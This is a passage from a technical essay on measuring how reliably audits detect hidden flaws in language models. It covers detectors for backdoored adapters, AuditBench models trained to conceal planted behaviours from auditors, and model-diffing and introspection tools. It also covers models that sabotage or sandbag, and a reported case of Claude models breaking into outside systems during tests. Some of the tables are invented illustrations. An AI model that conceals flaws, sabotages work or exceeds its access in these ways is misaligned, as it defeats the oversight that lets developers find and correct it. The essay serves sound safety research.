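2. Train 55 more clean adapters, for a total of 59, and set the threshold at their highest score. This would lower the bound on the false-positive rate from 53% to 5%. The new adapters should vary in training data and settings, and some should learn correctly labelled examples that begin with the trigger.
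3. Train about 20 adapters at each count from 11 to 14, with a new seed for each one. These would help to locate the detection limit for related phrases.
4. Train 59 adapters with 30 poisoned examples and test them with unrelated phrases. If the fitted curve is right, the detector has about a 95% chance of catching them all, which would support a 95% detection limit of at most 30 examples. The same test at 24 examples would have only a 58% chance of a perfect score.
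5. Train adapters with several hundred poisoned examples to check whether the outlier gap falls when a backdoor is very strong.
6. Repeat the sweep with several more triggers and fit a separate curve to each.

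## Detection limits of audits run by people and AI agents

The adapter detectors give each model a score and compare it with a threshold. A human or AI investigator instead chooses tools, reads the evidence and reports what seems wrong with the model. Someone else then judges whether that answer matches the planted flaw, so the detection rate depends on how answers are judged as well as on the tools.

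Like any detector, an investigator can raise a false alarm on a clean model. An investigator can also confidently name the wrong flaw in a model that has one. Suppose a model secretly favours one country and the investigator reports that it flatters its users. If the test scored only whether the investigator called the model flawed, this report would count as a success, but the developers would try to fix the wrong problem. The detection limit also depends on the investigator's time, access and skill. An expert who can search the training data may find in an hour a flaw that a beginner with only a chat window would never find.

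### One hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of human investigators. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human ratings of replies. The researchers invented 52 reward model errors, such as giving any recipe with chocolate a high score, and taught the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make them. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five. They concluded from this that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They also trained it never to admit this.

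Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. After the teams had explored it freely, the researchers told them about one of its odd behaviours and asked them to identify the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

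On the best-performing team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the crucial training documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that activated. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well. The autoencoder did better when the starting point was a chocolate-filled recipe, turning up features about reward model errors while the text search returned only more recipes.

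Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the teams had been interchangeable, three successes in four would be compatible with any rate from 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. For teams with data access, three successes in three support a rate of at least 37%. Even if data access made no difference, a single failure would fall on the team without it one time in four. The better evidence that data access mattered is that the successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and adds that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains a flaw.

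The test also had only one planted strength and no clean model, so the results give neither a detection curve nor a false-positive rate. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, so they never had to decide whether it was flawed.

Planting the same objective again can produce a model that is harder to audit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted it in Llama 3.3 70B and tried two methods that had worked on the original model. On the original, user persona sampling revealed something about reward model errors in 1.2% of samples, and asking the model to complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. On the new model, both rates were close to zero in 100 samples. A method with a true rate of 1.2% would find nothing in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so only the drop from 11.4%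 is clear.

Once people learn what was planted in a model, they cannot audit it again. An AI agent can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run it repeatedly on the same model and measure how often it succeeds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that uncovered a planted goal.

### Planting and measuring behaviours in AuditBench

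AuditBench makes such measurements on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to confess to them. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

The researchers trained half of the models, the transcript models, on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half, the document models, on 40,000 invented documents that described evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Before any training against confession, the document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%, according to the project summary by Sheshadri and colleagues.

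To make the models more secretive, the researchers had one AI system press them for confessions and another rewrite their replies to remove the confessions. With supervised training, the models learned from the rewritten replies. With Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), they also learned from the original confessions, marked as bad examples. KTO produced the more secretive models.

An AI that knew the planted behaviour wrote the 50 scenarios for measuring its strength, choosing situations where the behaviour ought to appear. The scenarios are a good check that the planting worked, but an investigator's own conversations may rarely create those situations, as in Lamerton and Roger's audits with Petri. One behaviour, which the researchers call contextual optimism, is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Suppose the model does this 90% of the time when a user claims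 to work there, but only one in 100 of the investigator's conversations includes that claim. The investigator then has a 24% chance of seeing the behaviour in 30 conversations, even if it appears strongly in the 50 scenarios.

Training can also introduce a flaw by accident. In 20% of the audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message too. Nearly all these transcripts came from models trained with KTO, and the cause was a mistake in their training data. An investigator could have spotted these models by this unintended error. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments, so the success rates they published earlier are not directly comparable with the corrected ones.

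### The agent and its 13 configurations

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 896 audits in each configuration, 16 per model.

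With three of the extra tools, another AI writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the tool returns all the target's responses at once. The researchers call this scaffolding. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
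| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri's standard audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format. Steering adds a pattern to the model's activations, here one that separates honest replies from dishonest ones.

Success rates varied widely by training method, which the overall averages don't show. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 87% of audits of document models with supervised concealment and 83% with KTO, but in only about 31% of audits of transcript models, as estimated from its overall rate. On transcript models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

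White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped mainly on the easiest group. The table compares the average of the five white-box configurations with chat alone.

| Planting method | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Supervised | +0.9 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

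An individual tool could still make a large difference. One behaviour was scepticism about specific AI legislation. In the document model with supervised concealment, the agent found it in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI regulation. With scaffolded text completion, it found the behaviour in 15. However, the researchers had tuned their tools on that model and 11 others. Measuring an unbiased detection limit requires models that were not used for tuning.

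### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the evidence separately from the audit, they gave a tool's output to an AI model and asked it for ten guesses without further investigation. They also gave an AI judge the right answer and had it decide whether individual outputs pointed towards that answer.

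In two thirds of the audits that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. Scaffolding helped by generating many inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

Misleading output was a greater problem with other tools. Models steered towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent pursued. After reading Petri's reports, the agent questioned the target roughly one-third as often as with chat alone. In half of these audits, it used its questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

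The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy and the audit failed. A detection limit for the tool's evidence would therefore be lower than one for the complete audit. To find out whether the evidence or the agent's interpretation was at fault, an experimenter can save the evidence from each failed audit and ask a second investigator to interpret it.

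### Correcting for lucky guesses

AuditBench reports success rates without a false-positive rate. The agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour and always makes ten guesses, of which nine can be wrong without lowering its score. Some successes may be lucky guesses, especially when the planted behaviour is flattery, a common fault in chatbots.

Clean models can show how common such luck is. The experimenter runs the agent on them and marks its guesses against each of the 14 behaviours. Suppose flattery appears among the guesses in 40% of clean audits and the agent succeeds in 50% of audits of flattering models. If the agent guesses in the same way when it has found nothing, the share of audits in which it truly finds the flattery is

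(0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 17%.

For a rarer behaviour that never appears in guesses about clean models, a success rate of 50% needs no correction.

The 896 audits per configuration cover only 14 behaviours. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average over these 14 estimates the success rate for behaviours in general with a standard error of about 9 points. Running the agent more times on the same behaviours will not reduce this error. Comparing tools on the same 14 behaviours cancels some of the variation between behaviours.

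### Is AuditBench a strength ladder?

AuditBench varies the behaviour, the planting method and the concealment, but it does not vary any single quantity in graded steps. Concealment comes closest, with two levels for each model. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51% for models trained on documents with supervised concealment and 22% for models trained on transcripts with KTO concealment. These groups differ in both planting method and concealment, and neither rate corresponds to a known signal strength.

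Sheshadri and colleagues publish each model's strength and success rates only as charts, so testing precisely whether the agent more often finds behaviours that the models show more strongly would require scoring the models again. The models are available, and the project's Hugging Face page, auditing-agents, lists 154 of them, including versions based on Qwen.

The published counts suggest that no single strength score will predict detection for every tool. With chat alone, the agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and excessive deference to users in 17. With Petri's reports, it found concern for animal welfare in 37 and deference in 41. Each behaviour was equally strong with both tools, but the order of their detection rates reversed because the tools created different situations.

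The released training data make it simple to build a true ladder of signal strengths. An experimenter could keep the total at 6,000 conversations and reduce the demonstrations from 3,000 to 950, 300, 95, 30 and zero, replacing them with ordinary conversations. AuditBench's training against confession adds another 1,000 demonstrations to preserve the behaviour, so an experimenter who used it would have to reduce that number in the same proportion.

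### Later methods on the same models

Later tests confirm that how well a tool appears to work can depend on the planting method. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* (2026) subtracts the original model's weights from the finetuned model's and uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix of differences into simple patterns, ordered by size. The researchers kept only the largest pattern, hoping that it carried the planted behaviour and the smaller ones carried the training against confession. They asked the trimmed model 15 questions and gave its replies to GPT-5, which made ten guesses.

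This succeeded on 85% to 98% of document models but only 18% to 38% of transcript models. A likely reason is that the document models confessed readily before they learned concealment, so removing the concealment restores those confessions. It cannot make a transcript model describe something it never learned to describe. The researchers had not verified that the patterns separate in this way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a black-box method that performs similarly by exaggerating the differences between the word probabilities of a finetuned model and a reference model.

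Another approach trains a model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to AuditBench models. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Scaffolded text completion reached 58% in the corrected AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead is uncertain until someone tests both on the corrected models. Adapters can also vary between training runs, so Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained six with each method in *WaXup*. Adding blends of existing models to the training set raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points on average.

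Introspection adapters also produce many false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached theirs to two models trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose), 33.0% of replies mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models without that behaviour. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such reply would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only 19%.

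In their test on Llama with the reward model objective, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours over 100 questions, compared with two without it, but the model never stated the objective behind them. Whether this counts as a success depends on the marking rule. It would fail under Anthropic's rule for the four human teams, but pass under a rule that asked for any planted behaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* compares models that have a planted behaviour with models that lack it. The researchers finetuned a fraction of the adapter weights on examples related to a suspected behaviour and checked how readily the model learned it. Seven AuditBench models learned more readily than the original Qwen model, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. But the researchers had chosen these seven because they showed their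 behaviours clearly, so the result is little evidence that the method detects weak behaviours. The comparison is also imperfect because the original Qwen lacked AuditBench's other training. Five further pairs give a fairer comparison, because the clean model in each pair was also trained on examples, but of good behaviour. The planted models again learned the suspected behaviour more readily, although ten prompting attacks had failed to distinguish them from the clean models.

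### Different auditors, different results

The choice of auditor can change the result even when the target and instructions are the same. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to audit ordinary models for reward hacking and sycophancy. Reward hacking here meant using improper workarounds on impossible coding tasks, and sycophancy meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. Three AI judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10. Each average in the table comes from 20 conversations in which the auditor had no extra material.

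| Target | Auditor | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 7.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.70 | 3.35 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 2.35 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the Grok auditor would report reward hacking in DeepSeek but the GPT-5.6 auditor would not. Neither auditor was consistently more sensitive, however. The Grok auditor drew out more sycophancy than the GPT-5.6 auditor did when the target was DeepSeek, but less when the target was Grok itself. The second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

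Extra material also changed the scores. Giving the Grok auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the Grok target's average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3. When GPT-5.6 received records of Grok's earlier test answers and a summary of the test they came from, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary alone produced most of the increase across the pairs.

Nobody had planted these behaviours, so a higher score does not prove that an auditor is better. The higher-scoring auditor may have found a real tendency, or it may have created pressure that few users would apply. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before a full study. A graded test with planted flaws could also measure each auditor's detection curve and false-positive rate.

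### A graded design for investigators

Some tests already include both flawed and clean models. In a test at Anthropic, a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that overtly sabotaged their work and did not flag two benign ones. With only two clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 78%. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trains a clean model and a similar flawed one, and the other team must say which is flawed. Someone guessing would get five out of five pairs right only 3% of the time. The paired format suits auditors who will have a clean model for comparison. According to *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents that compare two models outperform those that examine one when the change in behaviour is subtle.

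A fuller test could follow these steps:

1. Fix the investigator's tools, data access, prior information and budget of time or tokens.
2. Train models at several strengths, and clean models on the same ordinary data. Train the clean models against confession too, or their openness may give them away.
3. Give every model a random code and shuffle the order. Tell the investigators that some models are clean, but not how many.
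4. Ask for a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a single named flaw with supporting evidence.
5. Write the marking rule before the first audit, with examples of near misses. Have two markers apply it without knowing the strength.
6. Decide in advance how to count refusals and unfinished audits. Slater and colleagues had to drop one auditor from part of their analysis because its provider's safety filter blocked some audits.

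Each strength needs several investigators and several separately trained models. For instance, four AI agents might each audit five models at every planted strength and 15 clean models, with no model used twice. The invented results below combine the four agents' audits.

| Demonstrations among 6,000 conversations | Models | Agent reports a flaw | Agent names the right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6 | not applicable |
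| 30 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 95 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 300 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| 950 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The false-positive rate is 10%, though it could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. A logistic fit with that rate fixed at 10% puts the 95% detection limit for reporting a flaw at about 940 demonstrations. The limit for naming the right flaw is about 2,400 demonstrations, assuming no lucky guesses. Anyone reporting only one of these limits would have to specify whether the agents were reporting a flaw or naming the right one.

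The agents may also differ from one another. The experimenter can add a term for each agent to the logistic curve:

ln(F / (1 − F)) = s × ln(x/m) + u,

where x is the planted strength, m the average agent's midpoint, s the slope and u the agent's skill relative to the average. If s is 1.5 and a weaker agent has a u of −1, that agent needs e^(1/1.5), or about 1.9 times, the strength to reach the same F. An average over the four agents would hide this from a company that could afford to run only one of them. The behaviour and the base model can have terms of their own if the test includes several.

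Combining investigators changes the false-positive rate as well as the detection rate. If each of five agents has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 67% of the time. If each also has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a clean model, at least one will do so on 23% of clean models. The team of five therefore needs its own detection curve, with the rule for combining verdicts fixed in advance.

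Human investigators need a different schedule, because someone who has found a behaviour once will recognise it at other strengths. With six people, six behaviours and six levels including zero, each person can be assigned every behaviour once and every level once. That takes 36 audits but gives only six at each level. At a true detection rate of 50%, the standard error would be 20 percentage points, and six audits with no planted behaviour would be too few to estimate the false-positive rate well. Human audits on this scale can show roughly where detection begins, but measuring the limit precisely would take many more people, or agents whose results closely match theirs.

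## What a measured limit says about a real model

A detection limit measured on planted flaws applies to the models in which the experimenter planted them. An auditor wants to apply it to a different model, whose flaws, if any, arose on their own. Chemists face the same problem when they develop a method on one kind of sample and use it on another.

### Matrix effects and recovery

Chemists call everything in a sample other than the substance sought the matrix. The same amount of a substance can give different readings in different matrices. Peat in soil holds on to benzene, for instance, so a laboratory that adds benzene to peaty soil measures only part of it, according to *Laboratory Quality Control Sample*, a commercial laboratory's help page. To find out how much a method loses, the laboratory spikes the real sample. It adds a known amount of the substance to one portion and analyses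 it next to an untreated portion. Then

recovery = (spiked reading − untreated reading) / amount added.

If adding 10 micrograms of benzene raises the reading by only 4 micrograms, the recovery is 40%. The matrix can raise or lower recovery, and the *Standard Guide for Spiking Organics into Aqueous Samples* warns that either effect can make a method useless for that kind of sample.

A method can recover a spike well and still miss some of what was already in the sample. As Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999) explain in *Harmonised Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information in Analytical Measurement*, the matrix (the rest of the sample) may bind an added substance less firmly than the "native" substance, which was there naturally or from manufacture. The laboratory then recovers more of the spike than of the native substance, so its result is too low even after it corrects for the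 losses it measured with the spike. Recovery measured in one matrix may not hold in another, even if both are cow's liver. Recovery can also change at low concentrations. If the glassware permanently binds one microgram of a substance, the loss is 1% when the sample contains 100 micrograms of it but 100% when the sample contains only one.

A spike also tests only the steps that come after it, as Burns and colleagues (2002) point out in IUPAC's recommendations on the term.

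For an AI model, the matrix is its family, size and training history. Lelle's thresholds for adapters, for example, did not transfer to some other base models and ranks. An experimenter should therefore plant graded signals in a model of the same family, size and training stage as the model to be audited. The stage matters because the training that turns a language model into an assistant might weaken or disguise a flaw, and a flaw planted in a finished assistant has not gone through that training. In a comment under a forum post by Marks about Anthropic's four-team audit, one of the study's researchers suggests that the model may have revealed its objective more readily because they did not mix the documents about that objective into the first stage of training.

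The invented tool with the suspicion score shows how much a change of model can matter. On the original small model, its 95% detection limit was a poisoning rate of about 0.74%. Suppose the experimenter repeats the test on a larger model and finds that the clean scores and the spread are unchanged, but backdoored models score lower.

| Poisoning rate | Average score, small model | Average score, larger model | Recovery |
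|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 2% | not tested | 0.38 | |
| 4% | not tested | 0.48 | |

Recovery is the rise in score on the larger model divided by the rise on the small one. For 95% detection, the average score must reach 0.414, which it does on the larger model at a poisoning rate of about 2.7%. Dividing the small model's limit by the 40% recovery would give 1.85%, but the tool would catch only 86% of the larger models at that rate. A correction factor measured at one strength is a poor substitute for a new detection curve on the larger model, because the score does not rise in proportion to the poisoning rate.

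Measuring a full curve on a large model may take too many resources. A smaller check follows the clinical guideline of using 20 samples to verify a limit that someone else has established. The experimenter plants 20 flaws at the claimed limit in the new kind of model. If the limit holds for that model, the tool will catch at least 17 of them about 98% of the time. If the detection rate has dropped to 70%, it will catch that many only 11% of the time.

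### Traces of narrow finetuning

How an experimenter plants a flaw can matter as much as the model that receives it. Many model organisms come from narrow finetuning, in which all the training examples concern one subject or behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training leaves a trace in a model's activations even when the model reads unrelated text.

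They examined 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. Another six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model and the finetuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text.
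2. For each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the finetuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages.
3. Translate each average difference into words, for example by inserting it into a simple prompt and recording which tokens the model predicts next.
4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the activations while the finetuned model answers everyday questions, and read the answers.

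In step 3, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the finetuning, depending on the model. A cake-baking model produced "Culinary" and "masterful". In step 4, the researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and its response included "cat coffee".

The researchers gave this evidence to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the finetuning was for. The agent could also send prompts to both models. An AI grader that was given the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents had access only to ordinary replies.

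| Agent's evidence | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the agent earned it by saying that the training was about baking cakes. The 91% therefore measures how often the agent could tell what the training was about, which is easier than saying what is wrong with the model.

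Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can make better predictions by shifting towards cakes all the time. When the researchers removed this shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

They then tried to remove the traces by adding up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text to the 40,000 training documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 passages shrank the traces substantially. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, step 4 had almost no effect on the subject of the replies. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 passages reduced the traces to the level of the comparison, but the model also believed the false facts less. The other two models lost much less of their belief, so they are better evidence that a trace can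 shrink while the planted flaw remains. The experiment covered only small models and one kind of flaw.

A tool that reads these traces will have a low detection limit on narrowly trained models, but the limit may be much higher for a flaw that arose during broad training. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after ordinary chat training, and they describe the traces in their test models as "artificially strong". They recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but they cannot rule out other side effects of narrow training.

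The experimenter could expose the problem by training a clean model on 40,000 documents containing true facts about baking cakes. If the tool flags this model as readily as the model with false facts, it is detecting narrow training rather than the flaw. Measuring the detection curve with and without the added web text would show how much of the tool's sensitivity depends on the trace left by narrow training.

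### Why auditors still need planted flaws

Only planted tests have known answers, which is why Anthropic planted a known objective in a model before four teams audited it. Natural flaws that have been discovered can supplement planted tests but not replace them, because the flaws people discover are probably the easier ones to find.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that better training against confession made AuditBench's models harder to audit, and a model with a natural flaw may have had no such training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a reason to expect some natural flaws to be blatant. A flaw that appears only in unusual situations may never have come up in training, so the model would not have learned to hide it. But an audit is also less likely to come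 across such a rare flaw.

Both kinds of distortion can occur in one test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher distinguished three sabotaging models from two benign ones. The team's auditing agent obtained incriminating statements by prefilling replies and reading the models' private reasoning, which may have worked only because of how the team had planted the sabotage. But the two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone.

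A detection limit measured with planted flaws can be too low or too high for a real model. Narrow training mostly helps tools that compare a model's internals with those of its original, so the limits measured for these tools may be too low. Training a model not to confess its flaw mostly hinders tools that rely on conversation, so their limits may be too high. These errors may not cancel out when an experimenter uses both kinds of tool.

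Sometimes a natural flaw comes to light and shows what an audit missed. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", although it had seen milder forms before. In a simulation of a similar situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

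If the simulation is a fair guide, this flaw was strong in the situation that triggered it. But Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. As with Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalties, a limit measured in scenarios designed to trigger a flaw may not hold in an ordinary audit.

### How to read "nothing found"

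Suppose 10% of the models an auditor might examine are flawed, half of them strongly and half weakly. The tool detects 95% of the strong flaws and 10% of the weak ones, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models.

| Model | Number | Alarm | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Strongly flawed | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Weakly flawed | 50 | 5 | 45 |
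| Total | 1,000 | 97.5 | 902.5 |

Of the 902.5 models with a clean verdict, 47.5 are flawed, so a model that passes has a 5.3% chance of a flaw. An auditor who had tested the tool only on strong plants would assume a 95% detection rate for every flaw. That auditor would expect the tool to miss five of the 100 flawed models and would estimate the chance as 5/860, or 0.6%, about one-ninth of the true risk.

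The clean verdict lowers the chance of a strong flaw from 5% to 0.3%, but leaves the chance of a weak one at about 5%. The general rule is

odds of a flaw after a clean verdict = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − γ),

where d is the detection rate for that flaw, γ is the false-positive rate, and the odds compare models that have the flaw with sound ones. For a strong flaw, the factor is 0.05/0.95, which divides the odds by 19. For a weak flaw it is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the detection rate is no higher than the false-positive rate, a clean verdict gives no reassurance at all.

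The auditor needs a tool with a lower detection limit, because a second tool with the same detection rates would not help much. Even if the two tools' errors were independent, a model that passed both would still have a 4.8% chance of a flaw.

The starting figure of 10% is invented, and for a real model this figure is usually a guess. The next table shows how much the result changes with this figure, again with half of the flaws strong and half weak.

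| Share of models flawed before the audit | Chance of a flaw after a clean verdict | The same chance if every flaw were strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |

A report should give the detection rates and false-positive rate and let readers do this calculation themselves, because they will disagree about the starting figure.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk assessment, raises a similar doubt about treating the absence of observed problems as evidence that there are none. Anthropic argues in part that it would probably have noticed if its models were severely misaligned across many situations. Mowshowitz replies that the company failed to notice about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Mowshowitz still thinks such widespread misalignment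 would probably have been noticed, so the disagreement is mainly about how strong this evidence is. Planting known violations among the test records and counting how many the company's checks catch would help settle the disagreement.

### What laboratories say about their own audits

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* reports how well the company's audits detected planted flaws. The table's last column gives the lowest detection rate consistent with each count at 95% confidence, calculated the same way as for the earlier tests in which a tool caught every model.

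| Models with planted flaws | Found | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Claude Sonnet 3.5 models with instructions to behave oddly | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models trained to be subtly misaligned | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Three overt saboteurs based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| One model, in the latest exercise, with harmful behaviour that the audit did not bring out | 0 of 1 | 0% |

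Anthropic says that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the latest one. That is generous to the first row, where an automated audit missed three of ten models. One of the three quietly underperformed on research, which could be mistaken for a lack of ability. In the second row, the audit rated all four misaligned models below their clean counterparts, but a brief review found concerning behaviour in all four clean models too, though less of it. An auditor with no clean model for comparison might have flagged the clean models as well.

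After the latest miss, Anthropic concluded that its assessment may not detect behaviours that occur rarely or never during audits and trial use. Its separate monitoring system did catch that model's harmful behaviour. The company also suggests using the share of possible inputs that trigger a model's misalignment as a rough measure of how widespread the misalignment is. That share would be a useful scale for grading planted flaws, although Anthropic does not report how the detection rate changes with it.

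Some rough arithmetic shows what such a curve might look like. The test by Treutlein and colleagues produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. An audit of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that appears in 0.14% of conversations, by the rule that n × p must be about 3. If conversations with the same starting instruction tend to turn out alike, the rate needed for the same chance is closer to 0.43%.

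An automated agent can, however, produce an example of sabotage without reporting it. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes into one report. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The automated report therefore had a higher detection limit than the conversations behind it, and a laboratory that relies on such reports should measure the limit of the report.

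The most complete sensitivity figures in the *Alignment Risk Update* are for monitoring rather than auditing. One monitor flagged 96% of sabotage conversations chosen for stealth and 72% of artificial examples of malicious reasoning, compared with 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. The rate on ordinary traffic lets readers judge the two detection rates. But the test sets differ in kind rather than by measured steps in strength, so the rates do not form a detection curve.

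System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often compare a model with its predecessors. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 in its system card as its most aligned model to date on its automated audit, and the card for Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression from an earlier model. These comparisons do not show how strong a flaw must be for the audit to detect it. Anthropic is more careful with another result in the Mythos 5.1 card. It classed the result of a test of influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and used simulated targets instead of people. When an audit finds no flaws of a given type, and its detection limit for that type has not been measured, that result should also be classed as inconclusive.

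Outside reviewers could ask for these detection limits. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* already compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are.

### What a report should contain

The table lists what readers need in order to apply a limit to another model. The examples use the invented tool with a midpoint of 2% and a slope of 3, and add a few details.

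| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity varied | Poisoning rate, at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of 10,000 examples |
| Delivered strength | Attack success rate of every model, averaging 62% at the lowest rate and 99% at the highest |
| Clean models | 60, with varied data and learning rates; false-positive rate 5%, or at most 12% at 95% confidence |
| Replicates | 24 models at each poisoning rate, each with its own seed |
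| Detection curve | 2, 4, 13, 21 and 24 alarms; logistic curve, assuming that detection eventually reaches 100% |
| Detection limit | 5.2% poisoning for 95% detection (90% interval 3.9% to 8.0%) |
| Highest strength tested | 8%; detection could fall above this |
| Model family | Name, size, training stage and share of unrelated data in the finetuning |
| Audit conditions | Queries per model, the auditor's prior information and the rule for raising an alarm |

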